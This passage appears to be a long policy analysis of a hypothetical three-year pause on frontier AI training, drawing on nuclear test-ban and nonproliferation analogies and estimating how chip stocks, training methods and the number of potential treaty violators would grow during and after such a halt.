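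The numbers of tests give a rough measure of catch-up. By the usual counts, the Soviet Union carried out 65 tests from 1955 to 1958 and 138 from 1959 to 1962, so it more than made up the tests it lost, even though the second period includes the halt. The United States carried out 145 and then 106, making up most of its lost tests. These counts measure effort, much as naval tonnage did in the case Heninger examined, and don't show how good the weapons were. The two countries were also competing and expected a ban that might soon stop them again, so they had a reason to hurry that developers leaving a long-planned pause might not have.

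### Which nuclear cases resemble an AI pause

South Africa is the least useful comparison for an AI pause. Its specialists moved on to other work after it disarmed, so its capacity has probably declined. An AI pause that let companies keep running their current models would keep many of the relevant people in daily practice. A closer parallel would require a ban long and strict enough to break up research teams, which Heninger suggested might happen when students and investors lose interest.

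Fogbank and the pits are somewhat more useful comparisons. Staff who run and maintain existing AI models might forget how to manage the largest training runs, just as American technicians could maintain warheads but no longer make every part of them. AI skills are newer, though, and much better documented. Engineers can store the code for a training run and run it again exactly, whereas nobody had a record of the impurity in Fogbank. They would still have to adapt the code to new chips and to a scale they had never tried, and a loss of experience would probably make that harder.

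Iran under the 2015 deal resembles an AI pause that also limits chips and research, but after 2019 it came to resemble one that limits very little. The most important difference is that most of the work in enrichment comes at the beginning, while in AI training it comes at the end. Enriching uranium to a level safely below weapons grade can therefore take most of the work needed for a bomb. If a dangerous model would take a hundred times as much compute as the largest permitted one, the permitted model represents only 1 per cent of the computation, even if developers could reach the dangerous model by simply continuing to train it. A cap on models therefore leaves most of the work undone, and anyone who broke the cap would need the chips to do it. Better methods can reduce the remaining work for an AI developer, but no discovery can reduce the separative work in the table, though a better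 centrifuge can do the same work with less effort.

The test moratorium is the closest match to an AI pause. It stopped a visible final step while design, computing and small experiments continued, and the side that had prepared in secret gained several months when the halt ended. An AI pause that covered only the largest training runs would leave developers in a similar position. But a weapons designer in 1961 had already built the device before testing it, whereas a large training run produces the model itself. Developers could plan such a run in detail and rehearse it on a small scale during a pause, but they would still have to carry it out afterwards. The Soviet Union needed two months to explode what it had prepared. An AI developer could be faster or slower, depending on how many chips it had collected.

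## How much computing power would build up during a halt?

A developer that spent an AI pause planning its next training run would still need chips to carry it out. The number it could gather would depend on how much the world's supply had grown during the pause, and therefore on who kept buying chips while nobody could train a stronger model.

### The stock in late 2026

A new AI chip may do several times the work of an old one, so analysts count computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the power of a single H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million units. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research institute that tracks AI trends, uses this measure, based on the speeds that manufacturers specify. Actual performance can differ.

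By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were in use if a chip takes three months to get from sale to service, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, total sales would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPUs it makes for Google, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

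The computing power that chip makers added each quarter grew even faster in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, at about sixfold a year. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of the world's output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025.

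### What adds to the stock and what reduces it

The stock of computing power grows because companies buy more chips and because each generation is better than the last. The price of Nvidia's leading chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, or roughly 30 per cent growth a year. Some of this gain came from less precise arithmetic, since halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so little is left to gain that way. Chips may therefore improve more slowly even without a pause.

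Chips also need buildings and electricity. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand. Leading chips do about 40 per cent more work per watt each year, but companies have been adding chips faster than that.

Working computing power would keep growing even if every customer stopped ordering on the first day of a pause, because units already sold would still be installed. If installation takes six months, 8 million of the 20 million units sold by the end of 2025 were not yet in service. Had a pause begun then, installing them would have increased the working stock by two-thirds within six months.

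Wear would shrink the stock of AI chips less than one might expect. The chips generally last several years, though people dispute how many. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because recent purchases make up most of the stock. Chips stop being used in the largest training runs well before they fail. For Nvidia designs since the V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. But chips become obsolete mainly because better ones arrive, so if a pause slowed that, the old ones would stay useful for longer. Old chips can also run models for customers, which frees newer ones for training.

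Chips that run existing services count toward the stock of computing power, but a developer can train on them only by taking them away from customers. If the pause ended as planned, most companies would presumably keep serving their paying customers and move chips to training gradually. A government that left the pause in a crisis could order companies to stop serving customers the same day.

### Three years at two speeds

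Suppose a pause lasts three years and then ends completely. If the stock of computing power starts at 52 million H100-equivalents and grows 2.5-fold each year, it will end up about 16 times as large, at about 810 million. If it grows 1.4-fold each year, it will end up about 2.7 times as large, at about 140 million. Both rates are illustrative. The higher one is close to recent growth, and the lower one is what might happen if demand fell sharply.

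The difference depends mostly on spending. The table shows how many times larger the stock of computing power would be three years into the pause, assuming it grew 2.6-fold in the year before and no chips wear out. Purchases in that year then make up 62 per cent of the stock at the start of the pause. If spending stays level and a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power each year, three years of purchases add 3.2 times the original stock (0.62 × (1.3 + 1.3² + 1.3³)), for a total of 4.2 times.

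| Spending on AI chips during the pause | A dollar buys 30% more each year | Chips do not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 12.0 | 6.8 |
| Stays level | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Halves at once, then stays level | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Stops at once | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The largest cloud companies have recently raised their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. The stock of computing power would grow sixteenfold only if they kept raising spending slightly faster than that. It would grow at about the lower rate if buyers halved their spending on the day the pause began. If spending stayed level, the stock would nearly triple even without better chips, because a single year's purchases are now so large compared with everything bought before.

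AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, split the growth differently. It projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, with a factor of 1.35 from better chips and 1.65 from a larger number of them. If the number of chips stopped growing and owners only replaced old chips with new ones, computing power would grow close to 1.35-fold a year.

Chip wear matters more in the slow case. If the stock grew 2.7-fold, chips from before the pause would make up 37 per cent of it, and losing half of them would reduce the growth to 2.2-fold. If the stock grew sixteenfold, they would make up only 6 per cent, so losing them all would make little difference.

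A shortage of electricity might rule out the fast case, regardless of demand. If the average chip in service becomes 40 per cent more efficient each year, a sixteenfold increase in computing power needs nearly six times as much electricity. The slow case could need no more electricity than at the start if owners replaced all their old chips with the newest ones.

These multiples are small compared with the growth of training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, which would amount to 69-fold growth over three years. At that pace, sixteenfold growth takes just under two years, and 2.7-fold growth takes less than nine months. If a company trained on the same share of the world's chips after the pause as before it, hardware alone would recover about two-thirds of the lost growth in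 the fast case and a quarter in the slow one. In Stein-Perlman's terms, this is between full catch-up and simple delay. Better methods would increase both figures.

The old trend would probably not have lasted, though. Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of computing power partly because the leading developers have taken a growing share of it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power. If theirs quadruples each year and the world's triples, they hold about 80 per cent within five years, and can then grow only as fast as everyone else. If training runs would have slowed to 2.5-fold growth anyway, the fast case would fully return developers to the path they would have followed without a pause.

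### Who would keep buying chips

Heninger argues that a pause would cut the demand that pays for better chips. This argument is strongest for TPUs, which, as he notes in his essay for AI Impacts, have no market apart from AI. A chip designer that expects no larger training runs has less reason to pay for a new generation, and a factory owner has less reason to build. Lower demand would both slow chip improvement and reduce orders, and the table suggests that the drop in orders would matter at least as much.

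A ban on training stronger models would leave most uses of chips legal. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's total, and they used part of that to serve customers. Uses for the rest include selecting advertisements and social media posts, running open-weight models, generating images, and doing research in biology and robotics. A pause at the frontier would affect these uses only indirectly.

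Customers also want more than companies can supply. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for the text that models produce appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of that year. During a halt, companies would have a good reason to keep buying chips to run the models they already had.

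However, some of the new supply would come from the pause itself. Chips that had been training new models would be free to serve customers, and companies could delay ordering more until those were fully used. Demand for existing models might also flatten once people had found the best uses for them, because much of the growth in demand so far has come from more capable new models.

Finance is probably the weakest point in the reply. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies that spend more than their operations bring in have to draw on reserves or borrow, and lenders would reconsider the loans if the law forbade better models. Long-term contracts would delay the effect. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power under such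 contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so its suppliers would have some income while they decided what to build next.

I would not expect either illustrative rate to hold for the whole of a three-year pause.

Level spending, which would roughly quadruple the stock of computing power, is a more plausible middle case. The terms of the pause could raise or lower that figure. If governments published an end date, companies would have a reason to stock up as it approached. If they left the date open, or adopted the pause after a disaster that also turned customers against AI, orders could fall by more than half.

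### From a store of chips to a stronger model

No single developer could use the whole stock. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working total, and it divided them between research, training and serving customers. The chips are also spread across many sites. Epoch AI lists one very large data centre with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, only 3.5 per cent of the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

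The location of chips matters for training because a training run splits one calculation among many chips, which must constantly exchange results. Chips in distant buildings need very fast connections to work together, and they still lose time waiting for data. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A pause would remove one of the main reasons for building such large sites, because companies can serve customers from many smaller ones. The total stock of chips might therefore grow quickly but be spread across smaller sites that are poorly suited to training.

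A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts gave the rule that a model three times as large takes nine times as much computing power to train, because it also needs more training data. By that rule, sixteen times as much computing power is enough to train a model four times as large on four times as much data. Developers could collect or generate the data during a pause, but they could not test at full scale whether it was good enough.

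Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The same reader guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips for training and runs on about eight. Chips stored during a pause could therefore run many more copies of an existing model as soon as the pause ended. But if the pause allowed commercial services, companies would have been adding copies all along, and the number would not jump at the end.

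Recent training runs give a rough idea of how long it would take to train a stronger model. The largest for which Epoch AI has an estimate, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each H100-equivalent does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, half the ideal speed in MIRI's calculations, a run of that size would take about two months on 200,000 of them, the size of xAI's Colossus 1 site in early 2025. On 700,000 it would take about two and a half weeks.

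A run sixteen times larger would need 8 × 10²⁷ operations. That would take almost nine months at the site with 700,000 H100-equivalents, or just over two months at a site four times as big. A company that already had the bigger site might need six months in total: two to move customers elsewhere and test the equipment, two to train, and two to find faults and test the model. The preparation and testing times are assumptions, though CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that it took about three months to bring new hardware into service, and later cut this to weeks.

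A cautious company would do an intermediate run first. A run four times the size of Grok 4's would take about two and a half weeks at the bigger site, and studying the result might bring the delay to three months. The stronger model would then arrive after about nine months. A company that had to build the site first would need another fourteen months, the time two doublings take at the recent record pace. Its model would arrive after twenty months without the intermediate run, or almost two years with it.

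In the slow case, a run 2.7 times the size of Grok 4's would take about six weeks at the site with 700,000 H100-equivalents. With the same allowances for preparation and testing, the model would be ready in five or six months. But the run would be a smaller step than developers have usually taken in a single year, and they would hardly need an intermediate one.

These times could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, and some runs in 2026 were probably larger than Grok 4's, so they would take proportionally longer to compute. The estimate also leaves out the months a company might lose to new faults that appear at an unfamiliar scale. Engineers who had kept large groups of chips running for customers would have some of the necessary skills, but no experience running a single calculation across millions of chips.

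### Chips compared with fissile material

New chips are easier to control than new fissile material. A single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, mainly in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory they use. A government that wants fissile material can either enrich uranium or produce plutonium in a reactor, and several countries have the technology for each. If ASML and TSMC stopped supplying the industry, few others could take their place for years. China is a partial exception because Huawei has its own manufacturing chain, but it accounted for only about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

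The existing stock is a harder problem, because stopping ASML's deliveries would not affect the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already sold. Most of these belong to private companies, whereas governments own most weapons-grade material or keep it under close guard. But ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It also estimates that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Inspectors could therefore cover most of the stock by dealing with a few large companies under one government.

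The remainder could still be enough for a violator. At the speed assumed above, about 32,000 H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training run in a year. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the number sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI says most of its sales estimates have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two. Governments with access to company records could count much more accurately, but they would need to account for more than 99.8 per cent of the stock to be sure nobody had set aside 32,000. Intelligence services might find the site anyway, since MIRI's researchers think such services could probably detect one with 10,000 H100s.

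Smuggling shows how far existing controls fall short of that. The United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers still brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* points to a gap in trade records as one sign of the smuggling: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The smuggled chips probably went to many buyers, so they could not necessarily be combined for one large training run. One country enforces export controls against the wishes of the buyer's government, so inspections that both governments had agreed to might work much better.

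The boundary between civilian and military use of uranium is partly physical, and inspectors can measure it. Nuclear power stations mostly use uranium at a low level of enrichment, and anyone who wants to turn their fuel into a bomb still needs an enrichment plant. AI chips have no such boundary, because the same chip can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model, and it looks the same while doing either. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were calculating, or how they were connected.

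Chips need a lot of electricity, which helps inspectors, whereas Schelling's plutonium could sit unnoticed in a freezer. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a site with 700,000 H100-equivalents would need almost 800 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. After three years of the usual gains in efficiency, the same computing power would need less than 300 megawatts, which is one reason to worry about better chips as well as more of them.

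Chips also lose their value much faster than uranium-235, which has a half-life of about 700 million years. If production stopped, hidden chips would gradually break down, and their owner would struggle to replace them. But this would take years, and the chips could still train a model for most of that time.

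## Do AI methods keep improving and spreading during a halt?

Chips stored during a pause become more useful if researchers learn to train the same model with fewer of them, through better algorithms or better training data. Neither needs a factory, and once one laboratory has a new method, others can often copy it. Better methods would therefore affect both the size of the jump in AI capabilities after a pause and the number of people able to make it.

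### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

MIRI's researchers assumed in their draft treaty that AI methods improve threefold each year. That figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which is based on models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it with two other figures, one of them a guess by Amodei, and all three are between about threefold and fourfold a year.

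More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* rises with the logarithm of its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same recipe, since only compute differs between them. Three families of LLaMA models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The least certain part of this calculation is *k*. Using the LLaMA 2 family alone gives a yearly factor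 of 4, using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls once some model has reached it. For each level, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. For 2023 to 2025, the median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average fell 60-fold. The author expected a fall of perhaps 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

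Catch-up is faster partly because followers can use distillation, training one model on another's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with only 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Compute counts usually leave out the teacher's training, so the saving looks like better methods. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. The slower frontier rate is therefore the better guide to a jump after a pause, while the catch-up rate is more useful for judging how widely existing capability will spread.

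Poor data explains much of the remaining disagreement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the estimates and finds that many rest on a handful of models, including one that implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Developers also tune models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. The writer, who worked on several of the estimates, guesses that the true rate is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. He finds it hard to believe that the gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 was a millionfold, as his guess implies, because their designs do not look that different.

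Better data may be part of the answer, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) tested this idea by training small models on different combinations of a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newest text gave the same results as the oldest with a twelfth of the compute, and the newest recipe did so with a little over a quarter. Together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

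That is half the usual threefold figure, or less. The runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and some methods only help at larger sizes. Large models may also gain less from careful filtering, because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Still, this kind of work could easily continue during a pause, because finding out which text is worth keeping doesn't require a record-breaking training run. It would eventually run into limits, since most of the collections were selections from the same scrape of the web, and people can only select from it so many times.

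### What larger runs contribute

If methods improve mainly because training runs grow, halting that growth would slow the improvement too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper had found between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older type of network called the LSTM to the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

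They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. If the trend continued up to the compute budgets of 2023, switching from LSTMs to transformers would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which also matters more at scale, would have contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all other improvements together a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

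The 2024 paper concluded that this kind of effect was negligible because the effect had almost no weight in its statistical fits. Experiments are better evidence than fits to past models, because newer models also tended to be larger, which makes the effects of size and date hard to separate. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 relies on extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested.

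If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of what people count as progress in methods is really growth in compute, which a halt would end. In a series of ever larger transformers built to the same modern design, efficiency improves by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against plain transformers. At small scale, they find a 76-fold gain over eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year, which is close to the result of the 2026 experiment on data. The gains are also very uneven. One change of architecture accounts for 72 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, so an average rate is a poor guide to a three-year pause, which might well contain no invention of that importance or might contain one.

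Discovering a method takes much less compute than benefiting from it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI listed 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who feared an endless pause.) For each one, he calculated the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the total speed of the hardware. If a law had capped researchers at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, they could still have discovered about half of the 36. Nine needed almost no operations, since many such changes only rearrange a calculation without altering its result. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight chips, and the MIRI draft would allow runs 250 times larger without permission.

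Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow progress in methods substantially, while Peter Barnett thinks such limits alone probably would not. The transformer fits both studies, even though they seem to disagree, because researchers found it using little compute and its advantage then grew with every larger run. A long pause could therefore leave developers with many promising ideas that nobody had tried at full size. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, on how often ideas that look good in small experiments disappoint in large ones. After a pause, developers would have to test which of their ideas still worked at full size, and some of those tests would be slow and expensive.

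Peter Barnett counts only what successful papers reported, which leaves out failed experiments, later tests at scale, the private work of closed companies and everything done after the first stage of training. The experiments he counts also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need 10²⁴ operations and about a thousand H100s. A pause that only stopped the largest runs from growing would leave plenty of room for experiments of that size. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would start to restrict them, although researchers who were short of compute would presumably use it more carefully.

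Companies that could not train larger models might put more effort into improving their methods. AI Impacts doubts that they could do much more than they already do, because people who scale up training runs cannot easily switch to inventing algorithms, and a company that could have improved its methods faster would probably have done so. An estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) supports this doubt. It found that OpenAI spent only 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs, so moving all of that to experiments would have increased the compute for experiments by a ninth.

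New chips would make a bigger difference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that more compute lets researchers test more ideas. During a pause, the number of chips could grow several-fold while the largest permitted training run stayed the same. Some of the best evidence that progress would continue during a halt comes from Epoch AI, which notes that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

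### AI systems as researchers

Permitted AI models could do part of the research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collect several reports of how much AI already helps. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a figure of about four times. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic count about eight times as many lines of finished code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

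None of these figures measures how fast methods improve. People are poor judges of their own speed, and more code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries. A programmer who works four times as fast may spend longer waiting for an experiment to finish.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore model the whole loop, in which better methods produce more capable AI, which adds to the research effort that produces better methods. With the number of researchers and chips fixed, the loop keeps accelerating only if each round adds more than the one before. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index of overall model performance, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the loop to keep accelerating. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since AI coding agents were launched, though they think this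 figure has been rising.

Nine is 60 per cent of fifteen, so each round adds about 0.6 times as much as the previous one. This ratio is too low for runaway growth, but it still amplifies human effort substantially. If human researchers increase their effort by 1 per cent, later rounds add 0.6 per cent, 0.36 per cent and so on, and the total approaches 2.5 per cent. The estimate is rough, and the true ratio could be well below 0.6 or above 1.

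A pause could break this loop. If the rules freeze capability, AI assistants stop improving, even if researchers discover better methods. If the rules limit only compute, better methods still improve the assistants, but more slowly than before. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 for frontier models that also get more compute.

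AI also helps with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose two processes each take half of the compute in a training run, and AI finds a way to do one of them with a tenth of the compute. The run then needs 55 per cent of the original compute, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that process needed no compute, the gain would be only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce spurts of progress that then stall. Test results are consistent with this. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they fail most of the harder debugging problems.

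Automated researchers may be better suited to improving training data. Ryan Greenblatt, whom *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites, thinks they could have found many of the past improvements by trial and error. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of data would slow an acceleration driven by AI research but not stop it. AI assistance is a good reason to think methods could improve as fast during a pause as before, even with the largest runs forbidden, but the evidence that they would improve much faster is weaker.

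### Three years of chips and methods

In the earlier example of a three-year pause, the stock of computing power grew 2.7-fold in the slow case, 4.2-fold if spending stayed level, and 16-fold in the fast case. If methods improve threefold a year, the same chips can do 27 times as much work by the end (3³). If methods improve 1.5-fold a year, the chips can do about 3.4 times as much. Multiplying the growth in computing power by the gain from better methods gives the growth in effective compute, which is the compute the old methods would have needed to match the new result.

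| Growth in computing power | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year | Methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 9 | 73 |
| 4.2-fold | 14 | 113 |
| 16-fold | 54 | 430 |

The range is about 9 to somewhat over 400, and it may be too narrow. If methods improved sixfold a year, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the largest figure would be about 3,500. But their estimate comes from years when training runs were growing, so it may include gains that a halt would prevent.

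Capability grows much more slowly than effective compute. By the formula above, multiplying effective compute by 9 adds 0.37 units of capability (0.168 × ln 9), and multiplying it by 430 adds 1.02. The second factor is almost fifty times the first, but the gain is less than three times as big. A gain of 0.37 is the difference between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, and 1.02 is about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Frontier models have been gaining 0.55 units a year, so these gains equal roughly 8 and 22 months of ordinary progress.

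Without a pause, three years at that pace would have added 1.65 units. Developers who used everything they had stored would jump by 0.37–1.02 units, recovering between a fifth and three-fifths of the lost progress, which is again between Stein-Perlman's two models. The uncertainty in *k* widens the range of the jump to about 0.26–1.2 units.

If the rules limited only compute, permitted models would already be using the better methods, and the end of the pause would release only the stored chips. Those chips would add between 0.17 and 0.47 units, or four to ten months of ordinary progress. The extra danger would come from how strong the permitted models had become by then.

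The logarithmic scale can also make a jump seem too small. Ho and colleagues found that their scores predict fairly well the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. In their fit, a gain of 0.37 units corresponds to tasks about four times as long, and a gain of 1.02 to tasks over forty times as long. With the larger gain, an AI that could do an hour's work before the pause might do a full working week's afterwards. Nobody knows whether the score or the task length better reflects danger. A single score also averages over many skills, so one dangerous skill could appear well before the average suggests.

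### How the methods spread

A halt gives slower developers time to learn what the leaders know. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, while a nuclear programme depends on scarce materials. Much of the copying is done openly. Peter Barnett lists 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek developed only five. He warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so his list probably understates how much DeepSeek borrowed.

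Published AI methods can include code that another team can run, which makes them easier to pass on than a weapons designer's unwritten skill, but they still leave some things out. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer that used one older training method, though another group has since shown that the method works nearly as well as its successor with the right settings. Finding such settings requires experience, which staff take with them when they change jobs. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, so the number of people with this experience has risen quickly. If a pause led to layoffs, some of these people might go to work in countries that had not joined it.

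Distillation spreads a model's abilities without revealing how its developer trained it. Epoch AI thinks it probably helped DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 within months, using less compute. A developer who learns from another company's model can approach that model's level with relatively little compute, but needs its own methods and chips to go further. During a pause, distillation would bring many developers up to the level of the best permitted model but wouldn't take them past it.

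In late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the measure used by Ho and colleagues, which is four or five months of progress at the usual pace. Open-weight models were perhaps six to eight months behind the frontier in September 2026, according to the figure used in the proposal for a limit based on breakout time. If the leading developers stopped and open-weight developers continued at the same speed, the best open-weight model would be about as good as the best permitted one within the first year of the pause. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict the release of open-weight models as well as the training of stronger ones.

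### More possible violators and smaller leads

Better methods let people with fewer chips do what only large companies could do before. At the speed assumed earlier, repeating Grok 4's training within a year would take about 32,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how many it would take after a three-year pause.

| Yearly improvement in methods | H100-equivalents needed after three years |
|---|---|
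| None | 32,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 9,500 |
| Threefold | 1,200 |
| 16-fold | 8 |

In every row but the first, the site would have fewer than the 10,000 H100s that MIRI's researchers thought detectable. Far more companies and governments could obtain 1,200 chips than 32,000. The last row extends MIRI's median rate of catch-up for three years, which is probably much too fast for a halt. Followers have been catching up partly by learning from improving frontier models. During a pause, those models would improve more slowly or not at all, and distilling the same model a second time saves little additional compute.

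Matching an old model is also easier than surpassing it. Suppose a dangerous model would take a hundred times as much effective compute as Grok 4. At the start of the pause, a violator would need about 3.2 million H100-equivalents for a year. Three years later, it would need about 950,000 if methods had improved 1.5-fold a year, or 120,000 if they had improved threefold a year. Few organisations have that many chips, and a site with even 120,000 would be hard to hide. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a small violator would also gain less from the new methods than a large one.

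AI Frontiers questions whether governments can control chips well enough for this to matter. It cites smuggling, predicts that Chinese manufacturers will eventually catch up, and suggests that open-weight models may soon be good enough for most commercial, criminal and military uses. The last argument is strong for dangers from existing models, but weaker for anything that requires much more capable ones, because building those would still take a very large training run even if good open-weight models were available.

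Even if each possible violator is weak, the chance that at least one tries to break the rules grows with their number. Suppose, with invented figures, that each has a 1 per cent chance of trying in any year, independently of the others. With five of them, the chance of at least one attempt is about 5 per cent a year, and with fifty it is about 39 per cent. Inspectors would also have to divide their attention among ten times as many suspects.

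A wider field, on the other hand, might leave any one actor with a smaller lead. AI Impacts lists this as a drawback of limits on training, since the leading companies lose their advantage while others catch up. An actor that broke out of the halt would then start from nearly the same place as its rivals. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a developer whose methods are twice as efficient as a rival's is only about two and a half months of ordinary progress ahead, and it loses that lead if the method leaks. A developer with ten times as many chips would be more than eight months ahead, even if everyone knew the same methods. After a long halt, a violator's lead would therefore depend mostly on how many chips it had gathered, and governments can count chips much more easily than they can keep a method secret.

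## Who is endangered by a jump, and what being first is worth

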